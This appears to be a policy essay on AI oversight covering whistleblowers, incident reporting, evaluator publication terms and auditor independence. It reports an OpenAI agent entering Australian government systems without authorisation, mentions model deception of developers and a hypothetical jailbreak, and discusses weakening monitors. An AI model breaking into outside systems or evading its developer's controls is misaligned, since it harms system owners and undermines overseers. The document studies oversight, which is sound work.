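### Who could raise an alarm about an unreleased model

Users and academics cannot probe a model before its release, so few people can notice a problem at that stage, and most of them depend on the developer in some way.

| Possible informant | What they might notice | Main weakness |
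|---|---|---|
| Employees | Skipped tests, ignored warnings, models missing from the official list | They risk their careers, and few may know the secret |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what employees see | They rely on the developer for access |
| Victims of an intrusion | Strange activity on their own systems | They may not notice it, or know that an AI model was responsible |
| Cloud computing suppliers | Unexpected use of computing power | They see how much the developer uses but not why, and it is a valuable customer |
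| The developer | Whatever its monitoring catches | It has the most to lose by reporting |

Lupia and McCubbins also count reports from the overseen party as alarms, so their conditions apply to a developer that discloses its own incidents.

The incidents of summer 2026 show how uneven these alarms are. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself, but it is a technology company with staff who could recognise an attack and a public platform for complaining about it.

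On 18 June, an OpenAI model got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. The government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September, from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the model reached four government systems. It used a public reporting page to make the server run its instructions, without an account or password. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure took "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

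Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the activity. It did so in mid-August, about eight weeks after the breach, and told the Australians about four weeks after that. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened those four weeks, but only the agency's own security staff or someone reading OpenAI's logs could have found the activity sooner.

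OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face incident led it to review its earlier training and testing. As with the Church Committee, an alarm about one failure prompted a search that found another. Whenever an oversight body confirms an incident, it should ask the developer to search its past records for others of the same kind, and should itself check a sample of that search.

The Australian government was also slow to act on the email. Staff read it the day after it arrived but didn't notify the country's cyber-intelligence agency until 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worry in Canberra. To respond promptly to outside alarms, an oversight body needs a published contact that someone monitors at all hours and a named person responsible for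 deciding what happens next.

These incidents can't reveal what share of failures outside alarms catch, because nobody can count the failures that no one has found.

### Protecting people who speak up

Employees are often the only people who can report failures inside a company. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, and the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), calls this protection "enhanced". It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

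An infrastructure engineer or an outside contractor might be the first to notice an unlisted model, yet neither clearly falls in that group. Other employment laws may protect some of them, but a frightened person shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether they are protected. An oversight body's founders should extend protection to anyone who works on a developer's systems, including contractors and embedded evaluators.

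Anonymity also protects a source less when few people have the information. If only eight people know about a model, a detailed report about it probably came from one of them. The body can protect its source by investigating the complaint during a routine inspection, so that the developer can't tell whether someone reported the problem or the inspectors chose the file by chance. This works only if routine inspections are common enough to make a chance selection plausible.

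False or trivial reports also cause problems. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, a paper by Prendergast, warns that outside monitoring can make officials worry too much about being investigated. A developer's staff might similarly avoid writing down doubts if every complaint led to a full inquiry. The body should start with a small check, such as asking for one log or test record, and expand the inquiry if it finds a discrepancy.

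### Incident reporting under SB 53

SB 53 also requires developers to report their own critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* Members of the public can report incidents too, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A report must give the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

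The law's definition of a critical safety incident, which was too narrow to catch the Hugging Face breach, covers four things:

- tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

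The Medicare breach probably doesn't qualify, because nobody has reported a death or injury. Even if it did, with a deadline 15 days after discovery, the news would have come only about eleven days earlier. The report would also have gone to California. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of who the state may share reports with includes the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but no foreign government.

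Developers should also report near misses, since these reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt. A better trigger for reporting would be any time a developer's model enters an outside system without permission, even during a test and even if it does no harm. The developer should notify the system's owner as soon as it has good reason to suspect a breach, and send the full explanation later. Ziosi likewise thinks California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

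Large developers must also summarise for the state any catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says they do this every three months. Unlike incident reports, these summaries don't depend on something having gone wrong, so they could alert the state to a dangerous unreleased model. But the state learns only about the risks that the developer recognised and chose to include.

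Honest self-reporting also depends on inspection. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If an unreported incident has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, the expected fine for hiding it is at most $50,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Raising the chance of discovery to 50 per cent would have the same effect as raising the fine tenfold.

### Failures that nobody will report

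Some failures don't produce an alarm because no single event looks wrong, so even an employee who saw every event might have nothing to report. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a research organisation, examined how developers use AI agents to write their own code. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, they found that safety margins can shrink through decisions that each seem reasonable. For example, staff may grant one more exception to access rules, remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, or handle a growing number of code changes without changing the review requirements.

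Replacing a model creates a similar gap. The new model behaves differently from its first day, but the monitoring rules are based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. The researchers worked from the companies' public descriptions, so they identified ways oversight could fail but did not measure how often it does. They recommend publishing summary figures and giving a designated auditor the full operational data. An inspector with that data could compare this year's access exceptions, monitoring rules and review times with last year's, which no outside informant could do.

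### Dividing the work

An oversight body should divide its effort between inspection and alarms according to who can see each kind of failure. If several independent people outside the company can see it, understand it and safely report it, the body can rely mainly on alarms. If only a few insiders can see it, the body should protect those insiders and inspect as well. If nobody would notice it or recognise it as a failure, the body has to rely entirely on inspection.

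| Kind of failure | Who can see it | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A released model gives dangerous help | Academics, rivals and some users | Mainly alarms, plus sample tests for misuse that users won't report |
| A model breaks into an outside system | A victim with good security; the developer, if it reads its logs | Compulsory reports and inspection of logs |
| Managers skip a promised test | A few employees | Protected whistleblowing and a sample of decision records |
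| An unlisted model runs inside the company | A few engineers, or nobody | Mainly inspection of computing records |
| Monitoring weakens over months | Nobody, in most cases | Scheduled inspection, comparing one year with the next |

To choose between inspections, the body can estimate p(1 − a) × d × harm for each kind of failure and divide by the cost of the inspection. This favours inspections for failures that are likely, serious, seldom reported and easy for inspectors to find. The estimates will be rough, but even a rough figure for a will stop the body from treating a lack of reports about an unreleased model like a lack of reports about a popular product.

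This work still has to be assigned when there are several overseers. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two overseers who want the same thing and see each other's findings. Because checking takes resources, each may leave it to the other, and together they do too little. This can happen with either patrols or alarms. The EU, Britain and California share information less freely than the overseers in the model, but the temptation is similar when everyone assumes that someone else has read the logs. For each row of the table, the overseers should agree in writing who inspects and how often.

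The body should also choose some inspections at random, including in areas where it trusts the alarms, to estimate the share of serious failures that alarms catch. If random inspections find ten serious failures and people had already reported only two of them, alarms are catching roughly 20 per cent of the failures that inspectors can detect. The true figure could be lower, since some failures escape both. If the body had assumed 80 per cent, it should move inspectors into that area before the next year without alarms.

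## Handling secrets and publishing findings

An overseer can find a serious failure and still be unable to act on it if its terms of access forbid it to tell anyone who could help. The senators who knew about the collection of phone records before Snowden's leaks were in this position. An AI oversight body will be too, unless it settles, before it sees any evidence, what it may disclose, to whom and how soon.

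### The Gang of Eight

The Congressional Research Service notes that US intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of significant planned activities as well as past ones. The law makes an exception for covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, which the president may in extraordinary circumstances disclose to only eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. By custom, this "Gang of Eight" attends the briefing without staff and cannot discuss it with colleagues afterwards.

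In July 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees on a programme that intercepted, without warrants, some international calls and emails of people in the United States. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices and released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* exposed the programme.

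Rockefeller knew that the programme existed and roughly what it did. He had nobody to advise him on whether it was legal or what else the equipment could collect, and the rules stopped him from seeking advice. The briefings also allowed President Bush to defend the programme by saying that leaders in Congress knew about it.

Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, accused Rockefeller of "feigning helplessness". The accusation has some merit, since Rockefeller could have kept pressing for a briefing with a lawyer present. But most of a senator's tools, such as hearings and budget amendments, need other senators' votes, and he could not tell them why he wanted those votes.

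Congress tightened the rules in 2010. When a president limits a briefing to the Gang of Eight, the other committee members must get a general description of it, and after 180 days the president must either give them access or explain why they are still excluded. An AI oversight body should adopt the same time limit. It should also insist that one of its engineers and one of its lawyers attend every restricted briefing, because a chair who attends alone becomes responsible for a secret without being able to judge it.

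Deadlines for disclosure should be stated in days. If the US president gives Congress no advance notice of an urgent covert action, the law requires notice afterwards "in a timely fashion". President Reagan did not tell Congress about arms sales to Iran for about ten months in 1986, and Justice Department lawyers argued that this phrase gave him "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify it.

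The body should also publish its confidentiality rules, because outsiders can't tell whether a restriction is reasonable if the restriction is secret. Talking Points Memo reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee forbade its former general counsel to describe how classified briefings work, including what members may ask.

### The Senate's report on CIA detention

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated suspected terrorists. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so committee staff had to read them in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied, after its contractors had checked each document. The agency agreed to reserve part of the network for the committee. Staff eventually received more than six million pages.

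In May 2010 staff noticed that some documents had vanished. According to Senator Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the committee, the CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages in two batches, most of them three months earlier. She said the agency first denied this and later apologised. Staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that, in Feinstein's account, agreed with some of the committee's harshest conclusions, although the agency's official response disputed them. Staff feared that the review would disappear too, so they took a printed copy of part of it to their Senate offices without the agency's permission.

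CIA employees then searched the committee's part of the network to find out how its staff had got the review, and an agency lawyer asked the Justice Department to investigate the staff. John Brennan, the CIA's director, dismissed Feinstein's complaint about the search. In July 2014 the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. A board he appointed later cleared the five, partly because the two sides had no clear shared rules for the network. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side.

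The committee's full report, which is still secret, ran to more than 6,700 pages. In April 2014 the committee voted to release a summary of about 500 pages, and the White House put the CIA in charge of deciding what to black out. In August the CIA produced a version with about 15 per cent of the text blacked out. After months of argument, the committee published the summary in December with about 7 per cent blacked out. The committee concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogations had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that the agency had misled Congress and the White House. The CIA published a rebuttal.

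The committee could instead have used the 1976 resolution that created it, which lets it vote to disclose classified information. The president then has five days to object personally in writing, and the full Senate can settle the matter. Negotiating took eight months, but it was safer for the senators, who might otherwise have lost a vote or been blamed if a name they released got someone hurt.

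### Who should host the evidence

Much of the trouble arose because the CIA ran the computers that held the files, which let it remove documents and search the investigators' work. A developer that supplies its reviewers' equipment could do the same. Anthropic provides the METR team with laptops and office space. Nobody has reported any misuse, but the Senate staff had been assured that their part of the network was private.

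The reviewer should keep its notes, drafts, interview records and copies of the company's decision records in secure premises that it runs itself. Model weights should stay with the developer, because their theft could be catastrophic and a reviewer can use them without holding a copy. For other files too sensitive to leave the developer's premises, the reviewer can record a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. With a list of hashes, the Senate staff could have discovered the first missing batch through a routine check instead of by chance three months later.

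Both sides also need a written rule on searches. If the developer suspects that a reviewer has taken something, it should be able to ask an independent investigator to look, but it should not search the reviewer's files itself.

### How much control the AI companies wanted

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that, according to these people, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October,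 while Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work with reviewers. It said that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it was not seeking sign-off on entire reports, that it mostly cuts confidential details, and that evaluators are free to tell readers when it has removed a lot. Even by these accounts, the companies can exert a good deal of control, especially over a new firm, which has the least standing to object.

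The companies worried most that evaluators embedded at one developer could carry its secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company staff watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Barring simultaneous work is reasonable, although it limits where scarce experts can work. Having staff watch the teams would do more damage, because an employee is unlikely to mention a skipped test in front of a company observer. Logging the files that evaluators copy would protect secrets without monitoring their conversations.

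A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, competitors and safety reviewers both want to know how much computing power a training run used, for much the same reason. The evaluators' September letter had asked for redactions to be narrow and to expire.

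Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a more basic reason to publish the evidence. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, there are no settled ways to measure it, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor can confirm. Investors can accept an accountant's one-page opinion because the accountant has followed rules that other accountants know. An AI evaluator's verdict still rests largely on judgement, so other experts need to see the evidence behind it.

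### What has changed since October

Two METR reviews of Anthropic, published sixteen days apart, had different publication terms. Anthropic could veto publication of the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or redact anything in it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the second, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

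Anthropic therefore cut far more under the terms that gave it less power, probably because the second team had seen extensive private data and so had many more secrets to reveal. The first team had read only the company's internal risk report. Publication rules matter more when reviewers have better access, and a company's restraint when reviewers see little doesn't reliably predict how much it will cut when they see more.

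The newer terms did let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of its report, but conceded in the private version that the factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only a reviewer who could read both versions and discuss the difference could have made that correction.

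Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could accelerate other developers. This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since a reviewer who worries about the pace of AI shouldn't want to publish information that could increase it. But withholding that information also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers who can't see the redacted text can't tell which motive was behind a particular cut.

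A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing text. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The refusal is harder to defend than the public redactions, because Members of Parliament don't compete with Anthropic and could have read the report in a guarded room. Since politicians do leak, Anthropic could have limited the reading to one or two members and a technical adviser.

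### Who decides on cuts, and how fast

If the developer decides what to cut from the published findings, it can remove embarrassing results along with its secrets. A reviewer who decides alone may publish a detail, such as a setting that would save a competitor months of work, without realising its significance. The best arrangement is for the developer to propose cuts, the reviewer to accept or contest them, and an independent arbiter to settle disputes.

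The American system for classified documents offers some support for allowing appeals. An interagency panel that hears appeals against refusals to declassify has released at least some further text in most of its cases. This suggests that the first decision-maker often withholds too much, though it doesn't show that most secrecy decisions are wrong, because people probably appeal where they expect to win.

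Speed matters more for AI than it did for the detention report, because an eight-month argument over redactions could outlast the model under review. Giving the developer ten working days and the arbiter another ten would limit the delay to about four weeks, and the reviewer could publish the undisputed parts after the first ten days.

Readers should also learn what kind of material is missing. Lucas Sato of METR, when asked about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, listed three cuts, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that they had not affected the conclusions. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. In November it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The right to report refused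 access is just as useful, because without it a reader can't tell whether a reviewer checked the computing logs and found nothing or never saw them.

### Different versions for different readers

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends being as open as possible, but giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. The table builds on this and adds a second reviewer.

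| Reader | What they should get | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Conclusions, methods, margins of error, the reviewer's ties to the developer, a list of what is missing | Techniques for misuse, test questions, genuine trade secrets |
| A regulator | The full findings and the evidence behind them | Working instructions for causing harm, except for named officials who need them |
| The developer | Each weakness, in enough detail to fix it | Unused test questions, which it could train on, and the names of confidential sources |
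| A second reviewer | Everything the first reviewer used to reach a disputed conclusion | The names of confidential sources |

A second reviewer partly answers Cotra's objection when the public can't see the evidence. If another team reads the redacted material and publishes whether it agrees, readers no longer depend on one group's judgement. The two teams should have different funders and staff, or they may miss the same problems.

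A full report for the government is useful only if somebody reads it. In 2015 Feinstein and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Justice Department had barred officials from reading the full detention report. The department seems to have feared that opening its copy would make the document subject to freedom-of-information requests. The law that sets up an AI oversight body should exempt full reports from such requests and name an official who must read each one.

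### Leaks and theft

A body that reviews several developers holds secrets from all of them, so a thief might learn more there than at any single company. The two attacks on METR in 2026 did little harm. In one of them, in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection point that METR had left exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). They failed, but METR treated the attack as a near miss and spent more on security.

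METR (2026) also describes how it guards secrets. It sorts information into six levels, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what the model writes. Everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR has no access to a model reveals something. METR logs slips and tests its security at least once a year. These precautions are sensible for a nonprofit, but a state intelligence service could probably defeat them, which is another reason to leave model weights with the developer.

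Limiting who knows a secret could leave the oversight body's staff with no one to consult about it. To avoid this, the body can divide its secrets by project and give each project team its own engineer, lawyer and security specialist. A biologist reviewing one company's model can then consult colleagues on the team without needing to see another company's files. Staff who leak for money or to help a rival should face serious penalties, with an explicit exemption for reporting a danger or a crime to the authorities.

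### A model publication clause

A short clause could put most of these rules into a contract or a statute:

1. The reviewer decides what its report says. The developer may ask for a cut only if the passage would (a) materially help someone cause serious harm or (b) reveal a trade secret whose value to competitors clearly outweighs its value to readers judging the risk. Embarrassment, lost sales and disagreement are not grounds for a cut.
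2. Within ten working days of receiving the draft, the developer must identify each passage, state the ground, and propose a substitute and an expiry date for the cut. The reviewer may then publish everything the developer has not challenged.
3. An arbiter whom neither side can dismiss rules on the disputed passages within ten more working days.
4. The reviewer sends the full report to the regulator on the day it sends the draft to the developer.
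5. The reviewer may always publish that the developer refused access or removed text, on what ground, and whether the conclusions depend on what is missing.

Suppose first that reviewers find a way of wording requests that makes a model explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. It works in 83 of 100 attempts. The developer asks to cut the whole finding under ground (a). The wording clearly qualifies, but the success rate does not, because knowing it hardly helps anyone make a pathogen. The public report can therefore give the rate with its margin of error (about 74 to 89 per cent) and describe the technique only in general terms.

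Announcing that a weakness exists, even without details, might encourage people to look for it. The developer could reasonably ask for a delay while it fixes the problem, and security researchers often give software companies 90 days. The expiry date in paragraph 2 prevents the delay from becoming permanent. If the developer can't fix the weakness by then, the public has even more reason to know about it.

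This case also exposes two faults in the clause. First, paragraph 4 would send a working recipe to a regulator, so the reviewer should keep that part on its own premises for named officials to read. Second, only the developer can ask for a cut, and it may not want to protect anyone else. If the same wording worked even better on a competitor's model, the developer might welcome its publication. A sixth paragraph should require the reviewer to withhold such details without being asked, and to promptly warn any other company whose models have the same weakness.

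In the second case, the reviewers discover that a manager approved a model's release two days before a promised safety test finished. The test later found nothing wrong, so publishing the finding would harm only the company's reputation. The company argues that publishing this would reveal its release process, a trade secret. The arbiter should easily reject that argument, because the finding shows the public that the company broke a promise and gives competitors nothing they can use. If a sentence also mentions how much computing power the test used, the reviewers can delete that figure and keep the date.

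The clause also needs to protect individuals. A junior employee who followed the manager's instructions should not be named, so paragraph 1 needs a third ground for withholding personal details that readers don't need. The manager's position should stay in, because readers need to know how senior the person who approved the release was.

Anthropic's November redactions would be a harder case than either of these. An arbiter might have upheld many of them, since details of how to speed up AI research could fall under both grounds. But someone other than Anthropic would have decided, and a regulator would have had the full text.

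## Independence from the developer and from the government

A right to publish does little for a reviewer who expects to lose the next contract for using it. Whether reviewers can be candid depends on who chooses them, who pays them, who can dismiss them and where they will work next. A body can be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR takes no funding from frontier developers but relies on them for access. A government testing centre is publicly funded, but a president or minister may be able to replace its head at short notice, and its staff may hope to work for the companies they test.

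### How a reviewer learns to avoid offence

In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in California's State Assembly, says evaluators have told her that they tread carefully because they want the companies "to let us back in". She wonders what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts. The evaluators are unnamed, and Bauer-Kahan was promoting legislation on the subject. Her worry is still credible, because METR has admitted that its need for good working relationships made it slower to contest redactions.

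An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to soften its reports even if nobody at the company threatens it. Suppose the auditor expects to make $2 million in profit from the developer over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client from 10 to 40 per cent. The harsh report then costs the auditor $600,000 in expected profit. If a softened report has only a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $12 million to make the harsh report the more profitable choice. A large accounting firm might have that much to lose, but a small evaluator with three clients probably doesn't.

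A developer can also end up with a lenient auditor even if no auditor softens a finding. Suppose half of all auditors are strict and half are lenient, and each reports what they honestly believe. The developer hires at random, but each year it has a 40 per cent chance of replacing a strict auditor and a 10 per cent chance of replacing a lenient one. Strict auditors stay for two and a half years on average and lenient ones for ten, so in the long run the developer has a lenient auditor 80 per cent of the time. Codes of ethics don't prevent this, because the auditors are already following them and reporting honestly.

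### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
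2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan lists what they then agreed.

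| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| An announced plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to review compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

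Under these terms, each company hires its own auditor, and nothing the White House has announced would stop it from replacing one it dislikes. The auditors may also start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The last commitment is weaker than the others because each company only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether they did.

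The board committee could make the auditors more independent. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, to hire, pay and oversee the financial auditor. If the accord's committees did the same, an executive whose controls failed an audit could not simply find another auditor. The directors would still answer to the company's owners, though, who lose money when a safety finding delays a profitable model.

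### California's two laws and a proposed third

California has tried to set standards for the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. OpenAI supported them, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for recognising them and the procedures for suspending them. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the results (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It must reach its conclusions free from the company's control, and must tell the state each year about changes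 in its funding that bear on its independence.

The ban on payment by results is sensible but deals with the less likely problem, since few developers would write a contract that paid extra for a favourable report. In the example above, the auditor receives the same fee whatever it finds, and the pressure comes from wanting the next contract. SB 813 does not remove that pressure, because the company still chooses whom to hire. The law also does not require any developer to have an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework.

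From January 2029, AB 1405 allows only people and organisations on a state register to audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, 2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or take on a client if another interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Each report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. Members of the public, including an auditor's own staff, can report misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register. The auditor must give the report to the company but does not have to send it to the state.

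The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred an auditor from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law prohibits seeking or accepting a job with the company only while the person is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as their part in it ends. A former employee must wait 12 months before auditing the company, but only if they had a material role in what the audit covers.

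Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a more ambitious bill, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. Its strictest rules would require companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development to accept embedded evaluators assigned by the state (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). This would take the choice of evaluator away from the company, which neither of the signed laws does. The published summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators. If each company paid its own and could dispute their fees, it would regain some influence over them.

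| Reviewer | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? | Limits on joining the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company | The company | None announced |
| Registered auditor in California (from 2029) | The company | Usually the company | The company; the state can also strike the auditor off | No job-seeking during the audit |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Either side | None in law |
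| Evaluator under the ASSURE Act (proposed) | The state | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |
| CAISSI | The US government | Taxpayers | The administration or Congress | Federal ethics law |

### For and against private reviewers

Private reviewers can start quickly. A METR team was working inside Anthropic within weeks of Dario Amodei's offer, whereas California's register of auditors is still more than two years away. Private reviewers can also hire without civil-service pay scales or nationality rules, which is partly why so many people who know how to test frontier models work for them.

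Private reviewers' distance from politics may matter even more. The American government's own centre had stopped publishing its research on AI models by the summer of 2026, while METR published two critical reviews of Anthropic that autumn. A president cannot dismiss METR's staff or keep its reports inside a government department. A private reviewer can also work with developers in several countries without those developers suspecting that it will pass their secrets to a rival's government.

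The obvious argument against private reviewers is that they depend on the companies they review for income. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from selling it other services. A severe audit would have put both fees at risk. AI evaluators could have the same conflict of interest if they sold a developer safety advice or training data as well as audits. California's rule on relationships that impair independence might prevent this, depending on how strictly the state interprets it.

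Companies can also use private reviews as publicity. "Independently audited" sounds reassuring on a product page whether the auditors spent two years inside the company or two weeks querying one model. In California, SB 813 makes a qualifying audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. That could encourage companies to get audited, but it also rewards them for finding the least demanding auditor who qualifies. A reviewer's contract should forbid the company from advertising the review without stating its scope and linking to the full published findings.

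On balance, private reviewers are too useful to do without, and they currently have much of the skill. Their weakness comes mainly from the terms on which companies hire them. If a government chose the reviewers and guaranteed their access, it could keep most of their speed and expertise.

### Evaluators from the same circle

Paying evaluators differently would not address the complaint that many of them belong to one social and intellectual circle. They studied together, worked at the same few companies, share houses and friends, and read the same writers on AI risk. This makes some people suspect that they favour the leading developers. Others in the industry worry instead that people who entered the field because they feared AI will find danger wherever they look.

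Funding is also concentrated. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded many AI safety organisations, including Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator can therefore refuse every developer's money and still have an indirect connection to one, although this is not evidence of improper influence.

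Evaluators and their defenders reply that such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. They can also point to their published findings, several of which embarrassed the companies. METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports despite its many ties to the company. This is a good answer to the charge of favouritism, but it is less convincing on shared assumptions, because evaluators can't publish findings about a problem they have all overlooked.

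A second reviewer adds less scrutiny when both reviewers share the same assumptions. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same problem 9 per cent of the time. If their common training instead hides 20 per cent of these problems from both, and their other mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same problem about 21 per cent of the time, even though each still misses 30 per cent overall. Adding a third reviewer from the same background would barely help, because all three would still miss that 20 per cent.

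The September letter's call for several organisations with different expertise is therefore good, provided the expertise really differs. A bank fraud examiner or an air-accident investigator may know little about neural networks but a lot about how organisations hide their mistakes. They could join a review after a few weeks of training, with an engineer's help.

### CAISSI and the White House

Governments have their own interests in what a review finds. They may want to help a national champion, hurt a political rival's donor or keep a frightening result quiet until after an election. In November 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff.

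About six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior CAISSI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House were to report to both men.

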